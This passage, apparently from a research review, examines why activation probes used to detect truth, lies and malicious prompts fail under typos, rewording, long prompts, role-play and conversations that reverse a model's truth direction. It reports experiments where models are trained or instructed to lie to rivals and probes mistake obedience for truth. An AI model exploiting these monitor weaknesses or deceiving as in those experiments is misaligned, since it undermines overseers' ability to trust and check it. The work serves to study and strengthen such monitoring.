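The alteration's effect on the activations determines how much a second probe, trained on the altered texts, can recover. Suppose the activations of true and false statements are each normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every direction, and their means lie 2.5σ apart. The best linear probe then has an AUROC of about 0.96. The table shows three things an alteration could do to the gap between the means.

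| Effect on the gap | AUROC of the original probe on altered texts | AUROC of a new probe trained on altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| It halves | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| It keeps its size but turns by 90 degrees | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| True and false swap sides | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Only when the gap shrinks is every linear probe at that layer and position bound to do worse.

Testing only the original probe can't always show whether the gap has shrunk or changed direction. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an honesty direction with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording. On paraphrased questions, its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in every model, whether the paraphrase swapped single words or restructured the sentence. That drop could occur if the gap had changed direction or if it had almost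 vanished.

### Truth under altered wording

Haller and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the altered statements, so a poor result can't come from a failure to transfer. They used ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets. One dataset was True-False, Azaria and Mitchell's collection of true and false statements. The other three were multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, OpenBookQA needs some reasoning, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. For these three, they joined each question to one of its candidate answers and asked whether the pair was correct.

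The alterations included typos, which changed one to five characters at random positions, and punctuation noise, which inserted stray marks every 25 characters at its mildest and every five at its most severe. Others put the text in Yoda's word order, translated it into French or Spanish, or negated it. Negation also reversed the labels.

To put these changes on one scale, Haller and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity. For a text of N tokens u₁, …, u_N, this is

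perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)),

where P is the probability the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If a typo lowers the 1/8 to 1/2,048, perplexity rises to 16.

Haller and colleagues use perplexity as a proxy for how much similar text the model saw in training, which is usually impossible to check. OLMo's training data are public, so for that model they could count how often each six-token sequence had occurred. Across the versions of True-False, average perplexity and the logarithm of the average count had a correlation of −0.69. Replacing perplexity with the counts did not change their conclusions.

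AUROC fell as perplexity rose for all three methods. With Llama 3.1 8B on True-False, the slopes of the fitted lines were −0.43 and −0.46 for the two trained probes, one linear and one a small neural network. The slope was −0.64 for the third method, P(True), which uses no probe. It prompts the model with six solved examples and a question about whether the statement is correct, then compares the probabilities of the two possible answers. The next table gives the linear probe's slopes for seven of the models.

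| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.64 | −0.77 | −1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −2.14 | −1.42 | −3.35 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −0.69 | −0.47 | −0.68 | −1.39 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.69 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

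The largest model has the steepest slopes, and Haller and colleagues suggest that scale may make representations less robust. The slopes are weak evidence for that. They are described as standardised, but with a single predictor a fully standardised slope can't be steeper than −1, so they must have been scaled some other way. If altered text raises a larger model's perplexity less, the same loss of AUROC produces a steeper line. A flat slope is also ambiguous, because an AUROC that starts near 0.5 has little room to fall. Haller and colleagues left the 1-billion-parameter Llama out of their comparison of sizes for this reason, as its AUROC was only 0.59 on unaltered statements. Gemma's slopes of zero could reflect either robust representations or probes that never worked well.

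To check whether the decline came from questions the model couldn't answer, Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. AUROC was higher on these, but it fell at least as fast. For the neural-network probe, the slope was −0.67 on this subset and −0.53 on the full set, and for P(True) it was −0.67 and −0.59. So even when the model answers a question correctly in its original wording, its activations can separate right answers from wrong ones less well once the wording changes. The result doesn't show that the model would still have answered the altered versions correctly.

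### Lost information or unfamiliar wording

Some of the alterations may destroy the information a probe needs. "Lima is in Peru" has 15 characters, and five random edits could make the city or the country unrecognisable. A punctuation mark every five characters breaks up most words. If a careful human reader couldn't tell whether the altered statement was true, a low AUROC would not indicate a fault in the model. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that punctuation noise is unrealistic and say they used it only to push statements away from the training data. Lighter noise does much less harm. David and colleagues found that typing errors can disturb a probe while leaving the model's understanding of the text largely intact.

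Typos and stray punctuation make text both unfamiliar and hard to read, and perplexity can't separate the two effects. Reordering the words or translating the text is a better test because both keep all the content. Yoda's word order lowered AUROC roughly in line with the rise in perplexity, which supports the claim that unfamiliar text weakens the separation. Translation lowered AUROC more sharply without measurably raising perplexity. Machine translation errors might explain part of that drop, but otherwise something besides unfamiliar text must be weakening the separation.

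The results by topic don't show a simple link between familiarity and robustness either. For Llama 3.1 8B, questions on high-school world history had an average perplexity of 8.5, and their AUROC fell with a slope of −2.04. Questions on electrical engineering were less familiar, with a perplexity of 19.3, but the slope was only −0.20. Haller and colleagues infer that more training data on a topic may not make its representation more robust. But the history questions were about 13 times as long, so regular punctuation noise added many more marks to each one. They also started from a higher AUROC, 0.83 compared with 0.64 for engineering.

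Negation was the only alteration that did not worsen the trained probes' performance. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on ordinary statements often fail on negated ones, but a probe trained on negated statements separated true from false as well for these as for the originals, so the failure came from the probe and not from the model's representation. P(True) did get worse under negation, which means the activations could separate true from false negated statements that the model had trouble judging when asked.

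The 70-billion-parameter Llama shows the opposite pattern. All three methods use the same perplexities within one model, so their slopes are easier to compare. P(True) declined more slowly than the linear probe on every dataset, with slopes of −0.37 against −0.98 on True-False and −0.92 against −3.35 on MMLU. The model's answers evidently still reflected information that the probe could no longer detect. Each probe used only the last token's representation, at the layer that worked best on the unaltered statements, so some of the loss may be limited to that token and layer. The argument for a real loss of information is stronger in the 8-billion-parameter model, where P(True) declined about as fast as the linear probe or faster.

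Rewording probably weakens the model's own representation of truth to some extent. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the "truth" that models encode as consistency with most training examples, and say that it is generally robust for common facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* (2026) found that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned. False outputs based on a learned but misleading association had activations much like those of correct outputs. If a truth probe depends partly on signs of recall, any wording that hinders recall will bring the activations for true and false statements closer together.

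### Reversal in conversation

A model's activations depend on the preceding text as well as the wording of the current sentence. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how preceding sentences affect the scores of truth probes. A probe's score should change when an earlier sentence supports or contradicts the one being scored. TheScores did change in these cases, but they often also changed in response to context that should have made no difference.

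Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that the representation can reverse completely in long conversations. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions, with "Yes" correct for half and "No" for the other half, and gave the model every question with both answers. A logistic regression on the activation at "Yes" or "No" then learned to identify the factual answer.

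They summarise the result for a set of questions Q by a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)], summed over the questions q in Q,

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ the factual answer and a⁻ the other one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other −2, that question contributes 5. If both scores fall by 4, it still contributes 5, because the offset b cancels out. A negative margin therefore can't result from a threshold in the wrong place. It means that, on balance, the non-factual answers score higher. Because the margin is a sum, though, a few large reversals could outweigh many questions that kept their order.

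A short script was enough to make non-factual answers to new science questions score higher than factual ones. In the script, the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and two wrong answers follow, one of them that the Earth is larger than the sun. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way, and both effects also appeared in Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer. Gemma's own answers changed too, from 99% correct on general questions with no preceding text to 12% after the script.

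Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the first probe had tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, so they fitted a new one on questions with and without the opposite-day script, always labelling answers by whether they were actually true. The resulting direction no longer depended on whether the model had been told to answer falsely.

The new probe still reversed after conversations that drew the model into a role. One was a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues placed the transcripts before each question as though Gemma had written them. The probe's margin stayed roughly the same for general facts but became negative for questions on the conversation's topic. The factual answer to whether a model has conscious experiences is debatable.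 The correct answers to the chakra questions are less debatable, and a preceding conversation can't change them, so these questions are adversarial inputs even though nobody edited their wording.

The model's answers again changed along with its activations. Gemma's accuracy fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions and from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions. Its accuracy on general facts was still 95% after either conversation. The reversal appeared at every layer where factuality could be read reliably. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of context. Probes trained with contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, did worse, often falling below chance on the topic of the conversation and sometimes on general facts.

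Text that was plainly fiction had much less effect. After the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margins hardly moved. A story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious moved them more, but still far less than the conversations. So strange content alone doesn't cause the reversal. The reversal can occur without the model producing the conversation itself, and the result was similar when Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma live.

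### Truth or the current role

These results suggest that the direction tracks what the model's current role would assert. The clearest evidence comes from a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The scores switched back and forth as Gemma took each side, which would be odd if the conversation were altering a stable store of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues also added an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation in which the model criticises its earlier answers, and this moved the margin partly back, though not above zero. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes related work in which models drift away from their usual assistant persona in long conversations, particularly when they reflect on themselves.

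If the probe tracks what the model's current role holds to be true, it was measuring something other than truth from the start. In the training examples, nothing comes before the question, so the role is the ordinary assistant, which asserts true things. "True" and "what this role holds to be true" therefore give every example the same label. The opposite-day script doesn't separate the two, because someone playing that game still knows the real answer. They differ in the chakra conversation, where the mystic sincerely holds false beliefs. The representation does shift, since the same answer has a different activation after the conversation, but the probe's mistake would be the familiar one of learning a correlate of truth.

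Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives an extreme example of how such an ambiguity can mislead. In his game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained to read the true bit from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always identical with allies, so the first probe's training data could not distinguish them. They are always opposites with rivals, so that probe's AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

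Checking a probe on truthful conversations doesn't help catch this. In a version of the game where Llama-3.1-8B was instructed to deceive rivals, two probes were perfectly accurate with allies, but their AUROCs with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986.

Jayabahu's second probe had twice as many training examples as the first, and it may only have been reading a copy of the bit stated in the prompt. In a harder variant, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, so it was not just reading a copy there. However, the models lied less reliably in that variant. Lampinen and colleagues did not train a probe on the topic questions after a conversation, so another direction may still have ranked the answers correctly despite the reversals they found.

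### Whether a better probe survives role-play

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such a direction. They gave three models 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. For each of 1,486 questions, they collected a true answer from the ordinary assistant and a false one from the persona. They placed both answers after the persona's prompt so a probe could not succeed by recognising the prompt. The table gives average AUROCs for five probes that differ mainly in their training data.

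| Training data | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.595 | 0.171 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.613 | 0.607 |
| Simple facts and their negations, in chat format | 0.885 | 0.668 | 0.215 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.955 |
| Simple facts, negations and forced-opposite questions | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.988 |

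The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, which they trained on simple facts and forced-opposite questions. In a forced-opposite question, the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, and the training data include both answers, labelled by which is factually correct. Because the true answer is then disobedient and improbable, the probe can't use obedience or probability as a substitute for truth. On Gemma 4, adding these questions to the simple facts raised the AUROC from below chance to 0.988, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the model's own representation of truth had reversed. Linear probes could detect truth well under the personas, but most of the older ones had learned something other than truth.

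The probe's performance varies, and its worst result was 0.693, for the wizard persona on Gemma 3. On Gemma 4, the probe that relies on "Did you lie?" passed all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues ran for specific correlates but still had the worst AUROC in the table, so there must be correlates they haven't identified.

Von Klinski and colleagues' probe also didn't reverse, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' did, and this conflict is unresolved. Both groups used Gemma 3 27B, and Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day training resembles the forced-opposite questions. Von Klinski and colleagues set up each persona with a brief prompt and a single question, while the chakra conversation builds its role over many exchanges. They also read the token that ends the answer, not the word "Yes" or "No". Running their probe on the chakra conversation would show whether either difference matters.

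Other evidence suggests that role-play barely moves the underlying representation. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. They scored false statements that each figure would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. The model took on the identity every time, but these statements scored close to other false statements on the same topics. Fine-tuning it on in-character answers moved their scores only 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones.

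Von Klinski and colleagues object that the statements were in the user's turn, so the model might never have asserted them. Sturgeon and colleagues report that scoring the statements in the model's own turn instead made no significant difference. A prompt that openly assigns a character may also be more like Lampinen and colleagues' stories than their conversations, which would explain the weak effect.

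Sturgeon and colleagues found a larger shift in emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave broadly. In Llama 3.3 70B, false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible moved 28% of the way towards the average for true statements. They had trained a new probe on the altered model, so an outdated direction can't explain the change. When challenged, the model also defended false statements 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the models fine-tuned to play historical figures. The representation itself seems to have moved, but this happened because fine-tuning changed the model's weights, which rewording an input can't do.

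## The view that the fault lies in where the probe reads

A third explanation is that the model handles the altered input correctly, but the probe reads an activation that the alteration has disturbed. David and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B "What is the capital of Crance?" The model replied that the user probably meant France and that the capital is Paris. But the activation at the end of the message, where many probes read, was rotated 44 degrees from the activation for the correctly spelt question. If most failures are like this one, engineers can fix them by reading from another position, without improving the model or finding out which correlates the probe has learned.

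### How far a typo reaches

David and colleagues replaced single letters in 100 ordinary prompts of 100 to 300 words with their neighbours on the keyboard. They used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so that they could compare the activations token by token. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the activation at the token containing the typo rotated by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, depending on the model and layer, while its length hardly changed. The rotation showed no steady trend with depth.

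This disturbance fades to less than 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. Replacing a final question mark with a slash rotates the activation there by 60 degrees, and replacing it with a full stop rotates it by 25 degrees. Severe changes like the first fade at the same relative rate as mild ones like the second. The effects of two typos in one prompt roughly add up, so the disturbance after the second is 1.6 to 2 times what one typo would cause.

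The fading may be partly because models repair misspellings. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, asked models to name a word from its dictionary definition, using only definitions that each model could solve when they were correctly spelt. The models usually still succeeded with one stray character in the most important word, though accuracy fell from 100% to 86% in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and to 95% in the 27-billion-parameter version. They also identified the 0.5% of neurons that respond most specifically to typos. Switching these off in the smallest model cut its accuracy to 73% on misspelt definitions and to 84% on clean ones, so the neurons must have other functions too.

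### From rotation to score

The size of a rotation limits how much it can change a linear probe's score. Let h be the activation before the edit and h′ the activation after it, both of length R, with an angle θ between them. The distance between them is √(2R² − 2R² cos θ), which simplifies to 2R sin(θ/2). The score changes by w·(h′ − h), which cannot exceed the length of w times this distance:

|change in score| ≤ ‖w‖ · 2R sin(θ/2)

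David and colleagues measured θ at the marker that ends the user's turn, in layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the bound for the angles they measured.

| Change to the prompt | Tokens before the reading position | Rotation θ | Largest possible change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 | 4.7° | 0.08 ‖w‖R |
| Final question mark to full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 0.14 ‖w‖R |
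| Final question mark to slash | 1 | 26.4° | 0.46 ‖w‖R |
| Entirely different prompt | – | 34.6° | 0.59 ‖w‖R |

Dividing these limits by ‖w‖ gives distances from the decision boundary. A typo ten tokens back can flip the classification only if the activation lies within 0.08R of the boundary. A slash just before the position the probe reads could flip it from as far as 0.46R away. That slash moves the activation about three-quarters as far as swapping in a different prompt typically does.

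A rotation reaches the bound only if it moves the activation straight along w, and a displacement in a random direction falls far short of it. Large angles therefore mean that a probe could fail at this position, but finding out whether it does requires checking its scores.

### What a probe at one position loses

David and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 168,440 texts from 29 public datasets. The probe reads the end-of-turn marker. They then introduced up to five small errors into each test message, mostly near its end, such as a typo in the last word or a missing full stop. These errors cut the probe's detection rate at 1% false alarms from 97.4% to 85.4% but barely changed its AUROC.

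They had reset the threshold using the altered messages before measuring the 85.4%, so the probe really had become worse at ranking the messages that matter at a strict threshold. Most scores barely moved, and the median change for malicious messages was zero, but the worst-affected 5% lost 0.49 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

A small neural network reading the same position lost 12.5 points and the linear probe lost 12.0, so a more flexible boundary evidently doesn't help when the activation has moved.

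### Pooling over many positions

A probe can instead combine, or pool, the activations of many tokens. The simplest way is to average them. Attention pooling learns how much weight each token should get. If y_j is the activation of token j after a small neural network has transformed it, and s_j is that token's score, then

score = Σ α_j s_j, with α_j = exp(q·y_j) / Σ_k exp(q·y_k),

where q is a learned vector. Maximum pooling keeps only the highest token score. David and colleagues' versions of both methods use ten sets of learned vectors and add up the results. Their comparison covers errors near the end of the message and errors scattered through it, with a typo in every second word.

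| Probe | Loss from errors near the end | Loss from scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, end-of-turn marker only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, average of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention pooling, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximum pooling, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Losses are in percentage points of detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. The top row is strong evidence for the positional view. Scattered typos corrupted about half of the content words, yet they lowered this probe's detection rate less than about three edits close to where it reads.

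Averaging reduces the effect of local errors. Rotating one activation by 47 degrees displaces it by 0.8R but moves an average of 16 activations by only 0.05R. If typos rotate eight of the 16 by that much, the average moves by about 0.14R when the displacements point in unrelated directions, and by 0.4R when they all point the same way.

David and colleagues attribute the 16.8-point loss to uniform averaging, which, unlike attention and maximum pooling, cannot give damaged tokens less weight. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average of the last 16 tokens is also uniform and lost only 4.5 points. The neural network applied to each token before averaging may have amplified the damage.

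Averaging has a worse problem with long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini on short prompts and tested them on cyberattack requests placed among up to a million tokens of harmless code. The request is just as harmful with the code added, so this is a property-preserving change. The averaging linear probe missed 99% of these requests, and the attention probe missed 88%. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score 10 and 899,900 tokens of code score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone.

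Taking the maximum solves this but can cause far too many false alarms. One probe trained with attention pooling and then run with maximum pooling missed none of the long attacks, but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Even if each token independently had only a one-in-a-million chance of setting off an alarm, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would set one off about 59% of the time. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues prefer to pool with attention inside a sliding window of ten tokens and then take the highest window score. This design missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well but took 22 times the resources to train.

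Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on short prompts, which may explain some of these errors. The preferred design also missed 26% of attacks that build up over several turns of conversation, and the researchers conclude that probes need diverse training data as well as better pooling. On twelve public datasets where the test data matched the training data, ordinary attention pooling was among the best methods.

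Pooling doesn't always help. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared reading the last token with taking the average or maximum over all tokens. The last token was significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. However, the pooled versions reused a direction fitted to last tokens, which may not suit activations elsewhere in the text.

### Training on errors or reading later

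Engineers who want to keep a probe at a single position have two other options. The obvious one is to train on messages that contain errors. David and colleagues retrained their linear probe with a random mix of one to four kinds of error in each message. Detection on the altered test messages rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, which left a loss of 3.7 points, and performance on clean messages did not get worse. Although the training mix included changing a final full stop to a slash, that change alone still reduced detection to 93.8%.

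The more effective remedy is to change where the probe reads. The system adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and the probe reads at the end of that text. The model reuses the computations it has already stored for the message, and the system discards those for the added text before the reply begins, so the user sees no difference. A probe retrained at this position detected 99.3% of malicious messages when they were clean and 98.7% when they contained errors. The extra computation took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

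Distance from the errors accounts for only part of the benefit. Placing the suffix in a separate system message left about half as much rotation as adding the same suffix to the user's message. Detection on clean messages also rose by nearly two points, so the end-of-turn marker was a slightly poor place to read even without typos. David and colleagues tested the suffix's effect on detection only with errors near the end of the message. Scattered errors would be a harder test, because reading at a later position doesn't undo damage to half the words the model has read.

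### Reading from the wrong layer

A probe may also read the right token at the wrong depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The probes were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 scored false statements above true ones, with an AUROC near zero. Probes in the middle layers did well on both forms.

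The explanation seems to be that the model has not finished computing whether the statement is true in the early layers. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses under negation with a general one that marks truth regardless of negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounted for around 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. Sums and counting tasks needed deeper layers than simple facts did, so no single layer suited every statement.

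This fits the positional view, but it doesn't explain the failures on negation that Levinstein and Herrmann reported, since their probes read from the last layers of a different model. Poulis and colleagues also found that asking the model to assess a statement's correctness changed the truth direction and could improve its transfer to other factual statements. So the wording around the position where a probe reads can matter, as well as the position itself.

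### Unseen datasets

If position were the main problem, a well-placed probe should also do well on new data. David and colleagues tested this by leaving out one dataset at a time and retraining on the rest. On the seven datasets that contain both malicious and harmless messages, average detection at a 1% false-alarm rate was only 38.9% for the single-position probe and 46.3% for attention pooling, even without typos. For the single-position probe, unfamiliar data had therefore lowered detection by nearly 60 points, compared with 12 for typos. On one set of harmless conversations about using software tools, all five kinds of probe flagged at least 97% of the messages.

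The suffix raised average detection on the seven datasets to 47.2%, but typos lowered detection by 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 without it. These averages are hard to interpret, because typos can't lower detection much when a probe already detects almost nothing. On the two datasets where the original probe still detected more than 80% of malicious messages, typos lowered its detection by 8 and 11 points, close to the drop on familiar data.

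David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, investigated what wording the suffix needs. They tested probes on nine sets of malicious prompts, each time leaving the tested set out of training. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with using no suffix.

| What the suffix asks the model to do | Llama: AUROC | Llama: detection at 1% false alarms | Gemma: AUROC | Gemma: detection at 1% false alarms |
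|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | −9.1 | +0.6 | +17.3 |
| Label the message A or B | +3.6 | −8.4 | +2.7 | +17.6 |
| Label the message malicious or benign | +3.8 | +19.6 | +3.2 | +24.2 |

Moving the probe's reading position to after a neutral suffix made detection worse in Llama. The earlier study had found that a neutral suffix improved detection by about eight points on the same model, so the effect must depend on the wording or the datasets. Asking for a meaningful label helped in both Llama and Gemma. Probes that pool over many tokens also benefited from a suffix, typically by one to five points of AUROC in these models.

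David and Fomin's measurements on Gemma partly explain the improvement. Without a suffix, the difference-of-means directions for different kinds of attack were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.18. With a suffix that asked for a label, the average cosine rose to 0.90. Asking the model to classify the message seems to make it compute something it doesn't compute when it only reads the message. If so, the improvement comes partly from a change in the representation, even though an engineer only adds the suffix and has the probe read after it.

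### Disturbed reading or disturbed representation

The positional view assumes that the model still interprets the message correctly after the edit. David and colleagues' language-model judge rated the intent as preserved in 94.6% of pairs, but rated the model's responses to the clean and altered prompts as equivalent in only 76.6%. The responses were equivalent in 88% of pairs with errors near the end of the message, but in only 66% of pairs with scattered errors. In 27 of the 294 malicious pairs, the model refused one prompt and complied with the other.

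A different response doesn't prove that the model misunderstood, since a harmless rewording can also change the details of a reply. But the assumption is clearly safer for errors near the end, and pooling and the suffix correct for those almost completely. When errors fill the whole message, the model's behaviour changes more often and even the best pooling method loses nearly four points, some of which probably come from the representation.

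Haller and colleagues' altered statements worsened the model's own true-or-false judgements as well as the probes' performance. The model gives its judgement after a fixed question, which works much like a suffix. If the alterations had disturbed only the activation at the statement's final full stop, the later judgement should have held up better than the probes. It did in the 70-billion-parameter Llama but not in the 8-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the alterations damaged what the smaller model computes about the statement.

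David and colleagues' results also show that training a new probe on altered texts is an imperfect test of what information the model has lost. Their retrained probe still lost 3.7 points at the original position, while one that read after the suffix lost 0.6, so most of the information the retrained probe missed was still available a few tokens later. Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on the final token of short statements, where almost any typo falls within ten tokens of the token the probe reads. Their results may therefore overstate the loss, and probing the same statements after a suffix would show by how much.

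Where the probe reads best explains failures that occur when errors are near the reading point, when a harmful request is buried in a long prompt, or when a truth probe reads too early a layer. Damage to the representation is a better explanation when the model's own judgement also worsens, as it does with heavily altered statements. Neither explains most of the collapse in performance on unseen datasets, where the text is intact and every pooling method fails. A probe that had learned features specific to its training data would fail this way.

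One probe can have several of these faults. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a truth probe on false statements made in role-play. Reading at the end of the turn instead of at the statement's last token raised its AUROC from 0.628 to 0.900. But the probe still had an AUROC of 0.164 on questions where the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one obeys it. The new position gave a clearer reading, but the direction being read still mixed truth with obedience to instructions.

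## The view that probes inherit a general weakness of learned features

A fourth explanation is that probe failures are one case of a weakness that nearly all trained classifiers share. Researchers have studied this weakness mainly in image classifiers and have argued for more than a decade about why adversarial examples exist. If their theories also apply to probes, then improving the data, the model and the position the probe reads from would not be enough to prevent these failures.

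### Many small changes that add up

The simplest theory needs nothing more than a linear score. Suppose a change may alter each coordinate of an input by at most ε. The score rises most when every coordinate moves by the full ε in the direction its weight favours, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The total rise is

ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|wₙ| = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that this total can grow with the number of coordinates even though no single coordinate changes by more than ε.

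For a linear probe on an activation with 4,096 coordinates, where every weight has size 0.02, shifting each coordinate by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by 4,096 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.82. If each coordinate shifts up or down at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by √4,096 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.013. With four times as many coordinates, the aligned shift would move the score by 3.3 and the random one by 0.026.

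High dimension does not make a probe fragile by itself, because the gap between the classes can grow too. If the average true and false statements differ by 0.05 in every coordinate, each time in the direction of that coordinate's weight, their scores differ by 4.1, and the aligned change covers a fifth of that gap however many coordinates there are. A probe is fragile when its accuracy depends on very small differences across many coordinates. In the earlier example of two classes 2.5 standard deviations (σ) apart, which a probe ranks with an AUROC of about 0.96, the average true statement lies 1.25σ from the boundary. But a typical activation lies about 64σ from the average of its own class, because variation accumulates across 4,096 coordinates. A displacement 2% as long as that distance would bring the average true statement to the boundary. This figure is only illustrative, because real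 activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

Goodfellow and his co-authors tested the idea on logistic regression, the method behind many probes. Their classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Making each pixel lighter or darker, whichever hurt the classifier more, by a quarter of the range from black to white raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read the digits. They also compared defences for a small neural network that misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training it on images with random noise of the same size left its error rate between 86% and 90%, while training it on adversarial images cut the rate to 17.9%.

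The theory depends on a deep network behaving almost linearly near each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on image classifiers and found that they behaved significantly less linearly along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This is evidence against the theory for whole networks. But a linear probe is exactly linear in the activation it takes as input, so the theory's arithmetic holds for the probe itself. The objection applies only to the layers between the text and that activation.

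### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic shows how small changes add up, but not why training would produce a classifier that depends on such small differences. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the small differences predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The label y is +1 or −1.

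- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least some positive number ρ.
- It is robustly useful if the average of y·f(x + δ) is still at least some positive number γ when δ is the worst change in Δ(x), the set of permitted changes to x.
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and, after the worst permitted changes, no longer has even a non-negative average.

Suppose feature A is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 80% of the time. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the worst permitted change lowers that by 0.2, to 0.4, A is robust. Feature B matches the label 90% of the time, for a usefulness of 0.8, but the worst change lowers it by 1.5, to −0.7. Ordinary training takes only usefulness into account, so a classifier that adds up weighted features will give B more weight. B may also be a pattern that people can't see, so that reversing it leaves the image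 looking the same.

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from a training set. They used a model that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial images with their correct labels. For each training image, they altered the pixels of an unrelated photograph until this model computed nearly the same activations for both, then gave the altered photograph the training image's label. Patterns that the robust model ignored were no longer connected with the labels. A new classifier trained in the ordinary way on the altered photographs was much more robust than usual.

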